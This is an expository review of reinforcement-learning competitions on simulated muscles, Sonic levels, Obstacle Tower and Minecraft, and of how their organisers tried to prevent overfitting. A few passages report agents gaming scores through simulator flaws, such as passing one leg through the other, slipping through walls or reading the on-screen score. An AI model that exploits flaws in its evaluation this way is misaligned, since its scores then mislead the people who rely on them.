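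In the 2018 simulator, one leg could pass through the other. The third-placed team found that its agent sometimes crossed its legs this way, and added a penalty to stop it because the team suspected that this lowered the score. If crossing the legs had raised the score, a team that wanted to win would have had no reason to prevent it.

An agent that benefits from such a flaw is overfitted if the target is a real body. New seeds and hidden courses do not expose this overfitting, and a higher score on the hidden test may mean only that the agent exploits the flaw better. Organisers can repair the simulator or, as they did in 2017, compare the winning movements with measurements of people.

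An agent can use a simulator in an unexpected way without exploiting a flaw. In 2017 the fourth-placed team's agent began to step on large balls deliberately and push off from them. A person might do the same with a solid obstacle, so whether this was overfitting depends on how realistically the simulated balls pushed back.

Lowering the simulator's accuracy carries a related risk, since an agent may learn to depend on numerical errors that are absent during grading. Stelmaszczyk and Jarosik saw no significant change in their scores when they lowered it. In 2018, teams that used the faster, less accurate setting early in training switched back to the contest's accuracy before they finished.

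Exploitation can also help the people who build models of the body. *Learning to Run challenge* recommends using reinforcement learning to find errors and mistaken assumptions in these models. A search that tries millions of movements is likely to find weaknesses the designers overlooked.

### A reward based on footsteps, 2019

The organisers redesigned the reward for the 2019 contest, Learn to Move, to encourage more natural movement, as Song, Kidziński and colleagues (2021) explain in *Deep reinforcement learning for modeling human locomotion control in neuromechanical simulation*. The new reward compared requested and actual velocity only as averages over each footstep, because a person's speed rises and falls within a step. The organisers also made the penalty for effort much larger. Fully tensing all 22 muscles for the 25 seconds of a run would lose 550 points, when the maximum score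 was 1,500.

The figure had two intact legs this time. It had to walk to a target, stay there for a few seconds, and then go on to a second one, with a bonus of 500 points for each target. Only the top three of the 323 teams managed this, with average scores above 1,300. The organisers had supplied recordings of human walking and a reflex-based walking controller, but none of the three used recorded motion in training or built knowledge of walking into the policy.

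The winners, Zhou and colleagues, used the running-first curriculum that had won in 2018. Their figure could turn 180 degrees in a single step, walk to the target and stop, but its walk was less human than gaits specialists had already produced with purpose-built controllers. The second and third entries often shuffled sideways towards the target. Song and colleagues found the shortfall unsurprising, because an agent that must perform many movements is harder to optimise for any one of them. The new scoring had not removed unnatural gaits, even among the top three entries.

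Zhou and colleagues' learning algorithm trains several models of the environment, uses them to generate imaginary experience, and relies on a cautious estimate of reward where the models disagree. Outside the contest, it was also competitive with the best algorithms of the time on standard OpenAI Gym benchmarks. The entry's training curriculum, however, makes sense only for a body that can run.

### From one hand to 290 muscles

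The series resumed in 2022 as MyoChallenge, with new organisers and a much faster simulator. Caggiano, Durandau and colleagues, in *MyoChallenge*, introduced the first event by noting that turning an object in the hand without dropping it takes more than 35 muscles. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MyoChallenge 2025*, list the tasks since then:

| Year | Hand and arm task | Leg task |
|---|---|---|
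| 2022 | Turning a die; rotating two Baoding balls in the palm (39 muscles) | None |
| 2023 | Grasping and moving objects (63 muscles) | Playing chase tag (80 muscles) |
| 2024 | Passing an object between a natural and a prosthetic arm (63 muscles) | Walking over varied ground with a prosthetic leg (54 muscles) |
| 2025 | Returning table tennis balls (273 muscles) | Taking a penalty kick (290 muscles) |

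The 2024 event drew over 50 teams, according to *MyoChallenge 2024*, and the 2025 event drew 69. Because the body and task change between editions, the series is a modest test of transfer. LNSGroup, one of the leading teams in 2025, tried DynSyn, a method that had succeeded in earlier editions by grouping muscles that work together. DynSyn could not solve table tennis without further adaptation, even though the simulator was the same.

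The 2025 organisers asked for a "general policy" in both events (MyoChallenge, 2025) and tested for it in two phases. In phase 1 of the table tennis event, every ball arrived at the same velocity from almost the same place. In phase 2, balls could land anywhere on the agent's side at various speeds, and the paddle's weight and the ball's friction also varied. The final test used hidden settings, some of them outside the phase 2 ranges, which gave some protection against uncertainty overfitting. For example, a paddle could weigh 90 to 200 grams instead of 100 to 150.

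Many entries had learned to return little more than the phase 1 serve. The eleven teams that beat the baseline in phase 1 returned 76% of balls on average, but the nine teams that returned any in phase 2 averaged 31%. The team CIAO fell from 96% to 1%. Some phase 2 balls may have been impossible to return, but that can't explain CIAO's result, because three other teams returned at least 60%. CIAO's phase 1 entry was badly overfitted, judged by the stated goal of a general policy.

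ActingAI won with 64%. BioSyn came second with 60% and LNSGroup third with 61%, because teams within 10% of each other were ranked by muscle effort. With only 100 test balls, a score of 64% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could not reliably separate the three.

### How the 2025 winners controlled so many muscles

ActingAI divided the table tennis task into three parts. A planner used the physics of ball flight to predict where the ball would go, and calculated the position, angle and velocity the paddle needed at contact. A policy trained with PPO then chose target angles for the joints, and a fixed controller converted those angles into muscle signals. The policy therefore chose 32 numbers at each step instead of 273, which made the search for good actions much easier. Training took 51 hours on one workstation.

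The controller contains nothing about table tennis, so it could be useful for other tasks with the same body. The planner is specific to the game, and all three leading teams relied on something like it. Wang and colleagues also tried standard PPO and another common algorithm with default settings, and neither returned a ball. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these two trained for 10 million steps, at most a tenth of ActingAI's training, but it suggests that knowledge of the task contributed a great deal to the winning scores.

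Servette MyoClub was the only team to score in the penalty event. It started from *KINESIS* (2025), a policy that had learned to walk by imitating 1.8 hours of recorded human movement. The team trained the policy first to reach a target and then to kick, and transferred the result to the contest's environment. The entry scored in every phase 1 trial but in only 32% of phase 2 trials. Phase 2 had mostly moving goalkeepers and varied starting positions, but it also halved the time limit to ten seconds, which must have hurt a figure that approached the ball slowly. Part of the drop may therefore reflect slowness rather than overfitting to phase 1.

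Even when the figure scored, it kicked the ball only lightly. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of the gap between optimising a competition score and reproducing how athletes move. Although the entry suited the contest better than any other, it is little help in understanding how a footballer takes a penalty.

### What biomechanists learned from the controllers

A specialised controller can still be scientifically useful if researchers study how it works. Biomechanists often describe muscle activity in terms of synergies, groups of muscles that act together. A few synergies usually account for most of the variation in muscle activity, which can lead researchers to ignore the rest.

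Alberto Chiappa, Alexander Mathis and colleagues won the Baoding balls task in 2022 with a policy trained through a curriculum to rotate the balls in a simulated hand. When they studied the muscle patterns that the policy had learned, they found that patterns explaining little of the variation still mattered for control. Servette MyoClub, which also included Mathis, found the same in its football player in 2025. Simplifying muscle control by keeping only the patterns that explain the most variation may therefore remove something the controller needs.

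The specialisation was appropriate here because the researchers wanted to know how a hand with 39 muscles can perform this particular skill. The finding also held up in a different body and task. But both results come from artificial networks controlling simulated muscles, and the human nervous system may solve the problem differently.

NeurIPS (2026) accepted 16 competitions for its next conference, but no MyoChallenge, so the 2025 edition is the latest in the conference's series. Work on better measures has continued outside the series with *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for whole-body muscle control that uses physiological metrics alongside its tasks.

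## Unseen levels of one game in the OpenAI Retro Contest of 2018

From April to June 2018, the AI company OpenAI ran a contest on the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, in which the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. Agents could practise on the game's published levels, but OpenAI scored them on levels that it had made for the contest and kept secret from the entrants. OpenAI explained in its announcement, *Retro Contest* (2018), that researchers usually tested an algorithm in the environment where they had trained it, which favours algorithms that memorise well. A new Sonic level keeps the same rules and controls but changes the whole course, whereas the MyoChallenge tests varied details such as a paddle's weight.

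### A million timesteps on each level

The contest's benchmark, described in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), contains 58 levels from three Sonic games, with 11 reserved for testing. The games group their levels into zones, and levels within a zone share scenery and objects. Each test level comes from a zone that also supplies training levels, so during testing an agent meets mostly familiar objects in an unfamiliar layout.

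Contest entrants could train their agents on any data. The agent could then keep learning for 1 million timesteps on each test level, or about 18 hours of play at roughly a fifteenth of a second per timestep. With unlimited time, an agent could learn each level from scratch and would not need earlier experience. The contest rules, preserved in a Chinese blog post, *openAI的比赛retro contest的一些细节设置(Detail)*, also limited computing time to 12 hours per level. OpenAI ran a separate copy of the agent on each level, so nothing it learned on one test level could help it on another.

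An episode ends when Sonic finishes the level or loses a life, or after 4,500 timesteps. Its score is

9,000 p + b,

where p is the fraction of the course that Sonic has covered and b is a bonus for finishing, equal to 1,000 (1 − t/4,500) if Sonic finishes after t timesteps and zero otherwise. The level score averages all the episodes in the million timesteps, including those in which the agent is still learning. Suppose an agent covers a fifth of the course in half of its episodes, then learns to finish in 2,250 timesteps and does so in the other half. It scores (1,800 + 9,500)/2 = 5,650, although by the end it plays almost perfectly.

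Nichol and colleagues ran five methods on their 11 test levels and asked four people to play the same levels:

| Player | Earlier practice on training levels | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 1,489 |
| JERK | None | 1,904 |
| Rainbow | None | 2,749 |
| Joint Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| Joint PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 |

Rainbow learns to predict how much reward each action will bring and reuses stored experience. JERK is a short script that takes no input from the screen. It runs right and jumps at random, goes left for a while when it stops making progress, and replays its most successful button sequences more and more often. It still beat PPO. The human players had one hour on each test level, while the agents had 18.

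### Joint training followed by fine-tuning

Joint PPO learns in two stages. It first trains one policy on all 47 training levels at once. Nichol and colleagues ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, each on a training level, and averaged the neural network updates computed from each copy. This stage took hundreds of millions of timesteps. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, the agent starts each test level with this policy and continues to learn by ordinary PPO for up to a million timesteps.

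Joint training roughly doubled PPO's score. It helped on ten of the eleven levels, but about a third of the total gain came from a single level in Green Hill Zone, where the score rose from 2,477 to 8,769. On the remaining level, in Star Light Zone, the score fell from 2,134 to 1,445. After about 50 million timesteps, further joint training still improved the policy on the training levels but no longer on the test levels, which Nichol and colleagues describe as the point where overfitting begins.

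They also acknowledge that joint PPO, the best method with earlier practice, beat Rainbow, the best without it, by only 14%. That is a small margin for a benchmark meant to measure the use of earlier experience, and it meant a team could do well in the contest without using any.

### A leaderboard that OpenAI expected teams to overfit

OpenAI's results post, *Retro Contest* (2018), reports that 923 teams registered and 229 submitted entries. OpenAI ran 4,448 evaluations, or about 20 per submitting team. The leaderboard used five rough levels that OpenAI had made in a level editor, and each team got back a score and a video of its agent on one of them. OpenAI recognised that teams could easily overfit to these levels, so it did not use them for the final ranking. Instead, it ran the latest submission from each of the top ten entrants on 11 new levels made by skilled level designers, three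 times per level with different seeds.

*OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), one entrant's account, describes how a team could adapt to the leaderboard. The entrant wrote 20 versions of JERK, changing, for example, how long Sonic ran right before trying something else, and watched the video to see which obstacles stopped Sonic. The entrant usually kept the version with the highest single score, and later regretted this. The best score rose from 3,815 to 4,371. The entrant kept most changes simple for fear of overfitting to the one level shown in the video. The last two versions, which responded to an obstacle in the video, scored lower, and the entrant suspected that the changes hurt performance on the four levels the video did not show.

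The final test changed the ranking, but "not to a large extent", and the leaderboard leader also won the final. This fits the view of Escalante, Guyon and colleagues that a fresh final test limits overfitting to the leaderboard. However, OpenAI retested only ten entrants, so the final could not have shown whether a team with a sound method had finished eleventh behind teams that had overfitted to the leaderboard's five rough levels.

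### What the top three teams changed

The winning team, Dharmaraja, scored 4,692, followed by mistake with 4,446 and aborg with 4,430. OpenAI's own joint PPO scored 4,070 on the same levels, so the best of 229 teams improved on it by 15% in two months. The 16-point gap between second and third place means little, because joint PPO's average in the earlier experiments had a margin of error of 117 points over three runs. Joint PPO scored much higher on the contest levels than on the 11 levels in the table, which suggests that the contest levels were easier. The human score of 7,438 is therefore only a rough guide to how far the winners fell short of people.

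Dharmaraja, a team from the Chinese company Alibaba and Nanjing University, made three main changes to joint PPO. It used colour images instead of greyscale, added some common button combinations, and rewarded the agent for reaching screens it had not seen before. Alexandre Borghi, who competed alone as Aborg, also used joint PPO, but trained it on additional levels from Sonic games for other consoles, changed the network, and adjusted the learning rate because performance sometimes got worse early in fine-tuning.

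The team called mistake started from Rainbow, enlarged the network and changed two settings that control how Rainbow learns from its experience. It also tried joint training but found that this lowered its scores, so its agent began every test level with no earlier training on Sonic. The team finished second in a contest on the use of earlier experience, even though its runs reached the 12-hour limit before they were complete.

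Dharmaraja had a model that played the training levels better than the one it submitted. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How We Won OpenAI’s Retro Contest*, a republished summary of the team's account, reports that the joint PPO model averaged about 5,500 on these levels. The team then raised this to about 7,300 with imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy examples of good play. But it doubted that the improved model would play new levels well, so it submitted the joint PPO model without imitation learning. If the summary is accurate, the team avoided a model it suspected of overfitting because it expected a test on hidden levels.

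### Whether a team could "cheat"

OpenAI concluded that the winning solutions were general machine learning methods rather than hacks made for the competition, "suggesting that one can't cheat through this problem". The top three entries support the claim that the methods were general. None contained a map of a level or a script for a particular obstacle, and Dharmaraja had tried some Sonic-specific ideas without success.

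The second half of the claim goes further than the evidence. Nichol and colleagues had warned before the contest that Sonic-specific hacks might outperform general methods, and JERK, which encodes little except how to play Sonic, had already beaten PPO. The entrant who adjusted JERK by hand reports finishing around the 90th percentile. Scripts did not win, but most of the teams that used learning methods apparently did no better than the adjusted JERK.

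A general algorithm's settings can also encode knowledge of one game. OpenAI was surprised that some of the best entries were simply tuned versions of its baselines. Scores on eleven new Sonic levels can't show whether such tuning is environment overfitting, because settings that suit Sonic suit all eleven. Dharmaraja's list of buttons and Borghi's learning rate may work well in many games or only in Sonic.

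Agents can exploit Sonic in ways their designers did not intend. In the announcement, OpenAI showed a PPO agent that had learned to slip through the walls of a level to get further right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on the 47 training levels and examined which parts of the screen influenced their actions. The agents relied heavily on the timer and score display, whose numbers change as Sonic advances. An agent that saw only this display could still reach 5,000 points on the training levels. When the researchers blacked it out during training, average scores on the unseen levels rose by about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. Contest entries may have corrected such habits because, unlike these agents, they could keep learning during the test. The experiment still supports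 OpenAI's decision to use unseen levels, since the problem could not be detected from scores on the training levels.

The final therefore showed transfer from some Sonic levels to others. In *Gym Retro* (2018), published during the contest, OpenAI called this "the easier problem" and transfer between different games the harder one. With that post, OpenAI released software for over 1,000 games and said it hoped contestants' solutions would work on them, but it did not test any entry on another game. Running mistake's agent with unchanged settings on a few other platform games would have been an informative check, because that agent needed no earlier training.

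### The Obstacle Tower Challenge of 2019

Unity, which makes software for building video games, held a similar contest the following year. In Obstacle Tower, the agent climbs a tower of three-dimensional floors against the clock. A program generates the layout, lighting and contents of each floor from a seed (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, *Obstacle Tower*, 2019). Locked doors appear from floor 5, and from floor 10 the agent must also push a block to a target to open the way. Teams trained on 100 towers, and Unity tested their agents on five others. The best baseline agent climbed an average of 3.4 floors in unseen towers, while people climbed about 15.

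Unity announced that the winner, Alex Nichol, averaged 19.4 floors. Nichol was the first author of *Gotta Learn Fast* and had since left OpenAI. He first trained a classifier network to recognise objects such as doors and boxes, and gave the agent a record of what it had seen in the past 50 timesteps. He then trained the agent to imitate recordings of people playing the game, and improved it with a version of PPO that penalises the agent for departing too far from the imitated behaviour.

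Only this last part could be used in another game unchanged. The classifier recognises objects in Obstacle Tower, and the recordings show people solving its puzzles, so a new game would need new versions of both. The method is still useful wherever people can demonstrate the task, but it requires more preparation for each game than the winning methods in the Retro Contest. Another team trained one model for floors 0 to 4 and a second for floors 5 to 9. It averaged exactly 10 floors, because neither model could solve the block puzzle. Secret towers prevent an agent from succeeding by memorising layouts, but teams still have reason to build in knowledge of doors, keys and blocks, since every test tower contains them.

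Unity considered a harder test, in which the unseen towers would also have an unfamiliar visual style, but dropped it because its baseline agents failed catastrophically. Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020), in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, later tried it with the method that had come seventh, in a version of the game limited to ten floors. They trained new agents on three visual styles. These agents reached about floor 8.7 on the training towers, floor 6 on new towers in the same styles, and floor 1 on new towers in two other styles, even though the task was the same. In Juliani and colleagues' experiment, people also did worse in an unfamiliar style, but still climbed 9.3 floors. Nobody has reported how the winning agent would have done, and its classifier might have failed in the same way.

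*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition* (2020), by that contest's organisers, places both the Retro Contest and Obstacle Tower among competitions that focused on doing well in a given domain. That fairly describes what the two finals measured, although OpenAI had hoped for more.

### After the contests

In June 2018 OpenAI planned to hold another Retro Contest within a few months, but it seems not to have done so. In 2020 it instead helped organise competitions on Minecraft and on Procgen, where the final test included whole games that entrants had not seen.

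At least one result on Obstacle Tower is higher than Nichol's 19.4 floors. PyTorchRL's *Unity 3D Obstacle Tower Environment* reports an average of 23.6 floors on five test towers. PyTorchRL's developers ran that test themselves and counted the best of five attempts, so the two scores are not quite comparable.

OpenAI's repository for *Gym Retro*, the software behind the Sonic contest, has been read-only since 29 May 2026, but *Stable Retro, a maintained fork of OpenAI's gym-retro* (Poliquin, 2026) still receives updates. Poliquin lists five papers that mention Stable Retro, including one on testing language models in video games. None of their titles refers to Sonic, and there is little sign that researchers still use the 11 test levels to compare learning methods.

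## Retrained entries and disguised inputs in the MineRL Minecraft competitions

From 2019 to 2021, teams in the MineRL competitions at NeurIPS tried to train an agent that could mine a diamond in Minecraft. In this video game, players explore a world made of blocks, gather materials and turn them into tools. The game generates a new world from each seed, much as Obstacle Tower generates its floors. The organisers wanted learning methods that would work outside Minecraft, and not just in unseen Minecraft worlds, so they tried to stop teams from building in knowledge of the game.

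The organisers give their reasons in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*. Besides fitting only one domain, winning entries usually benefit from a lot of computing power and are hard to reproduce, partly because many competitions collect trained agents without the code that trained them. Repeating a contest for several years can make these problems worse, since teams learn to exploit the task and have less need for new methods. The organisers accept specialisation for tasks with practical value, such as self-driving, but see much less use for it in video games.

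### Twelve rewards on the way to a diamond

An agent starts at a random place with nothing. It has to chop wood, make planks and sticks, build a crafting table and make a wooden pickaxe, which it needs to mine stone. With a stone pickaxe it can mine iron ore, and with a furnace and an iron pickaxe it can finally get a diamond. The agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel image from its character's viewpoint and a list of the items it carries. It acts 20 times per second for at most 15 minutes, and earns a reward the first time it obtains each item:

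| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

The rewards grow so quickly that a few good episodes can determine an agent's average score. An agent that mined a diamond in one of 200 test episodes and scored nothing in the other 199 would average 7.9 points, enough for fifth place in the 2020 final.

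The time limit was tight even for people. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), a paper on Minecraft agents, reports that experienced players need 20 minutes on average to find a diamond. Those players have to craft items through the game's menus, though, while a MineRL agent could craft an item with a single action.

### How teams got around the 2019 rules

In 2019 the organisers already trained the finalists' code from scratch, with at most 8 million frames and six days of computing. To guard against overfitting, they also replaced the game's textures, the images that cover its blocks, with a set no team had seen and altered the action space for the final (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020, *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*).

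The rules banned some hand-written behaviour, such as switching from one policy to another after collecting a fixed number of logs. Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2021) explain in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* that teams could still specify actions by hand if the choice did not depend on the state of the game. This allowed small ready-made subpolicies, such as breaking a log and then placing a crafting table. New textures do not disrupt such a sequence as long as the actions have readable labels, because "craft planks" produces planks whatever the wood looks like.

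All nine leading teams simplified the set of actions, for instance by removing those that people almost never used. Milani and colleagues write that teams put a great deal of effort into this. A committee had to spend more hours than planned checking code for hand-written policies.

No team mined a diamond. The winning team, CDS, scored 61.61. It split the task into subtasks and learned partly from recordings of human players, gradually reducing the recordings' share of the training data. The second-placed team, mc_rl, learned entirely from the recordings and scored 42.41. The ninth-placed team, karolisram, used no human data and scored 7.87.

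Milani and colleagues point out that the top three teams in the final had a higher average score than the top three in the first round (48.27 against 44.33), despite the new textures. This is weak evidence of robustness, because none of the first round's top three teams appears among the final scores.

### Training every finalist under the same limits

The organisers retrained submissions again in 2020. In the first round, teams trained their own agents and submitted them for testing on hidden seeds. In the second, they submitted only their training code, which the organisers used to train agents from scratch on a private version of the game. Each run could use one NVIDIA P100 graphics processor (GPU) for up to four days.

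A team could have tried to hide a trained network in its code. Under the official rules, AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2020*, the organisers would therefore delete any file larger than 30 megabytes and block the running code's internet access, except for approved downloads. Teams could use publicly available pretrained networks, but not ones trained on Minecraft.

The limit of 8 million frames, including frames that an agent skipped, corresponds to about 111 hours of play, or 444 full-length episodes. Guss and colleagues mention that AlphaStar, an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, used 200 years of play. The 60 million frames of recorded human play did not count towards the limit, but most of them came from simpler practice tasks. Only 211 recordings showed attempts at the full diamond task, according to *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021).

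Retraining ensured that somebody other than the team could reproduce each result, which was impossible with the winning helicopter agent of 2009. It also stopped teams from winning with one very long training run. But the limits applied only to the organisers' run, so a team with more hardware could still try more settings before submitting. At MineRL's top speed of 300 steps per second, a full training run takes more than seven hours, so that advantage was considerable. Teams could also submit code several times in the second round, and only their best score counted.

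### Turning items and actions into unlabelled numbers

For the final, the organisers again changed the textures, and also the effects of actions and some of the game's dynamics. They could make matching changes to the human recordings because they had stored the data packets sent between each player's game and the server. They could replay a session from these packets and render it with different graphics.

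The main change in 2020 was that the organisers disguised the agent's inputs and actions. They trained one neural network, the encoder g, to turn an ordinary action or list of items into 64 numbers, and another, the decoder f, to reverse the process. During play, the agent received its list of items only in encoded form. To act, it had to output 64 numbers, which the decoder converted into an action such as "jump" or "craft a stick".

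Let X be the set of ordinary actions and Z the set of all lists of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The organisers trained the two networks to minimise

L = E_y[ d(f(g(y)), y) + H(g(y), Z) ] + E_z[ H(f(z), X) ],

where y is an action drawn from X and z is a list drawn uniformly from Z. They trained a separate pair of networks in the same way for the agent's items.

The reconstruction loss, d(f(g(y)), y), measures how much an action changes when the encoder disguises it and the decoder restores it. If two actions had the same code, the decoder could restore only one of them, and the agent could never choose the other. The organisers reduced this loss to 10⁻¹² or less, so the decoder restored actions almost exactly.

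The two H terms are hinge losses, which are zero inside the permitted set and grow in proportion to the distance outside it. For the codes,

H(z, Z) = Σ max(0, |zᵢ| − 1),

so a code with one number at 1.3 and all others within the limits costs 0.3. This term keeps the codes inside Z. The other hinge term makes the decoder turn every point of Z into a valid action, at least approximately. An agent that outputs 64 random numbers will therefore still do something the game allows.

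The organisers chose 64 dimensions because the codes needed at least as many dimensions as the original actions and items to preserve all the information. With many more dimensions, the agents might not have learned enough within four days.

The disguise made it very difficult to write rules for an agent by hand. Suppose a team wanted its agent to make planks once it had three logs. The team would have to know how the 64 numbers represented the number of logs, and which 64 numbers meant "make planks". Even if the team worked this out from the recordings, it couldn't use the knowledge in the final, because the organisers trained a new disguise for that round. The competition rules also banned attempts to get around the disguise.

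The camera image was not disguised. A tree's texture changed but its shape did not, and a team could design its method with that in mind. The organisers acknowledge this limitation, but they also wanted to encourage research on learning from images. The rules did forbid hand-written image processing, such as a filter that finds edges.

Teams could also infer an agent's progress from its rewards, even though its items were disguised. For example, an agent with a total of 19 points had just made a wooden pickaxe. At least three of the seven teams that scored in the final used the rewards to divide the task into stages.

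### Finding useful actions by clustering

The disguise also created a new problem, because the 2020 agents had to choose a point in a 64-dimensional space instead of choosing from a Minecraft player's small set of keys and mouse movements. Mao and colleagues, of team HelloWorld, tried the DDPG algorithm, which had been popular in the 2017 running contest, and got unsatisfactory results. Another team, NoActionWasted, failed when it trained agents directly on the disguised actions.

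Most of the leading teams solved this problem with K-means clustering, a standard method for sorting data into groups. It starts with K points, called centres, and assigns each human action to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of the actions assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. The agent can then choose from K centres instead of infinitely many points. Since people press useful keys much more often than useless ones, most of the centres correspond to sensible actions. The organisers' tutorial, *K-means exploration*, uses about 30 clusters and notes that even an agent choosing among them at random explores more reasonably than one choosing among all possible actions.

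The number of clusters matters because some essential actions are rare. An agent makes a crafting table only once in an episode, so with too few clusters that action may be merged into a larger group. NoActionWasted used 150 clusters for this reason. HelloWorld used 60 for chopping and digging, but first separated the actions that changed the list of items from those that did not. It could detect these changes from the 64 numbers without knowing what the items were.

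At least five of the seven teams that scored in the final used K-means. The organisers attribute its spread to their disguise, but all four baseline agents they gave entrants already used it.

Clustering automatically produced the short list of actions that teams had made by hand in 2019, and it needs no knowledge of Minecraft. It is also partly an adaptation to the contest's precautions, because most video games already give an agent a short list of actions, so the agent doesn't need to recover one from a 64-dimensional code. The technique might help with robots, whose commands are often continuous, but success in MineRL isn't evidence that it would.

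### The 2020 results and a later disqualification

In the first round, 36 teams scored above zero and 17 beat the best baseline, which scored 2.94. Only seven scored above zero in the final:

| Team | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| cit-ec.de | 6.40 | 72.51 |
| HelloWorld | 19.84 | 39.55 |
| michal_opanowicz | 9.29 | 13.29 |
| NoActionWasted | 16.48 | 12.79 |
| Rabbits | Outside the top nine | 5.16 |
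| MajiManji | Outside the top nine | 2.49 |
| BeepBoop | 3.11 | 1.97 |

The team cit-ec.de entered the first round in a track that allowed learning only from human recordings. For the final, it moved to the track that also allowed 8 million frames of interaction with the game, and its score rose from 6.40 to 72.51. The team trained one network to predict future reward from an image and a second to mark the part of the image responsible for that prediction. The second network learned to pick out tree trunks without anyone labelling them.

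*MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports in a footnote that the organisers retroactively disqualified the 2020 winner, which had scored over 70, for breaking the rules. They don't name the team, but only cit-ec.de had such a score. They also don't identify the rule it broke, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 72.51 points came from a legitimate method. HelloWorld became the winner, and the list of final scores in *SEIHAI* leaves cit-ec.de out. Neither the retraining nor the code review had exposed the violation before the organisers published their results.

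The average score of the top nine teams fell from 25.84 in the 2019 final to 16.42 in 2020, which includes two zeros because only seven teams scored. Without cit-ec.de, the 2020 average is 8.36 and includes three zeros. The new winner's score was 36% below CDS's 2019 score. The disguise probably accounts for much of the decline, but the organisers had also cut the training time from six days to four. They also received fewer submissions, which they attribute partly to the pandemic.

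HelloWorld's agent performed unevenly across the 200 episodes behind its final score. In 72 of them, it never got a log, often because it started in water or in a desert. In 47 episodes it stopped at 99 points, with a furnace and a stone pickaxe, and in another 14 it also found iron ore. These 61 episodes produced about 88% of its points.

### How much the entries still depended on Minecraft

The organisers concluded that the entries were "non-specific to the competition environment". They based this on the disguise, which they say completely prevented teams from shaping actions by hand, and on the final, where some teams scored higher than in the first round despite the changes to the game.

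Teams changed their code between rounds, so comparing the rounds does not measure robustness. HelloWorld's score doubled after the team added two subpolicies, one for making the stone pickaxe and furnace and another for finding iron ore. The best test would have been to train the same code on the old and new versions of the game, but the organisers report no such comparison.

The organisers also did not run any entry outside Minecraft to see whether it could learn something else, although the disguise would have made this fairly easy. A second environment with its own encoder and decoder could have used the same 64-number inputs and outputs, so the code could have run without changes. The organisers suggest this as the natural next step.

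HelloWorld's entry probably could not have done so. Mao and colleagues divided the task into five subtasks: chopping trees, making a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, making a stone pickaxe and furnace, and searching for iron. Each subtask had its own subpolicy and learning method. The team did not need to specify in the code which number stood for wood, because they had already built the order of Minecraft's items into the entry's design. For the wooden pickaxe, the agent ignored the camera image, since crafting depends only on the items it carries. For the stone pickaxe and furnace, it tried the relevant actions at random until it had both.

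Mao and colleagues call the method domain-agnostic and say that it generalises well to new environments, but they tested it only in Minecraft. They also say they divided the task using "human priors", meaning what people already know about it. The organisers recognise that teams knew they would be playing Minecraft and that this influenced the structure of their entries, especially the choice of methods that divide the task into stages.

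The disguise therefore kept knowledge of Minecraft out of individual rules and features, but the overall design still relied on it. Dividing a long task into stages is useful in many domains, but these five stages suit only a game with these tools. Someone would have to work out new stages for another domain.

The 2019 winners tested one part of their method outside Minecraft, providing the kind of evidence that was missing in 2020. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) also applies the idea of gradually using fewer human recordings to simpler tasks, including landing a spacecraft and driving a racing car, and reports that it outperformed existing ways of learning from demonstrations. Their entry came from the contest with weaker protection against overfitting, but testing a technique directly on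 other tasks gives better evidence of how general it is than disguising the inputs does.

### The same task with and without restrictions

For the 2021 edition, MineRL Diamond, the organisers kept the 2020 rules in a research track and added an introductory track with almost no restrictions. In the new track, teams could read the items and actions in plain form, write behaviour by hand and train for as long as they liked. They submitted only the trained agent. Three teams appear in the final rankings of both tracks:

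| Team | Research track | Introductory track |
|---|---|---|
| X3 | 76.97 | 442.38 |
| WinOrGoHome | 22.97 | 645.55 |
| zhongguodui | 8.84 | 349.97 |

WinOrGoHome scored 28 times as much without the restrictions. Its agent mined a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes, the first diamonds in any MineRL competition. The team designed 20 useful actions, used its knowledge of the game to block some of them when they were pointless, and added more detailed rewards. It then trained the agent with PPO for 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the limit in the research track.

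That result combines knowledge of Minecraft with a huge amount of training, but X3's entry gives some idea of what knowledge can do alone. X3 wrote almost all of its policy by hand and used learning only for chopping trees. Its agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of episodes and mined a diamond in 10%.

Kanervisto and colleagues explain why hand-written rules help so much. Making a wooden pickaxe takes a few exact actions in the right order, which a programmer can write in a line or two. A learning agent needs those actions only once per episode, so it rarely gets to practise them. Many agents in the research track got stuck at this point. Learning worked better for finding a tree and walking up to it, which is hard to program.

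X3 also won the research track, with a score nearly twice HelloWorld's from the year before. According to *JueWu-MC* (2021), which describes X3's method, the agent found iron ore in 46% of the episodes in which it had completed the earlier stages, compared with 23% for HelloWorld's. Like HelloWorld, X3 trained a separate subpolicy for each subtask.

The fourth-placed team, JBR_HSE, divided the task in a way that required no knowledge of the game. It cut each human recording into equal lengths of time, trained one subpolicy on each part, and used a higher-level policy to choose among them. This was the most general division, since it could be applied to recordings of any task, but it scored only 10.33. The two entries differed in many other ways, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to the choice of subtasks alone.

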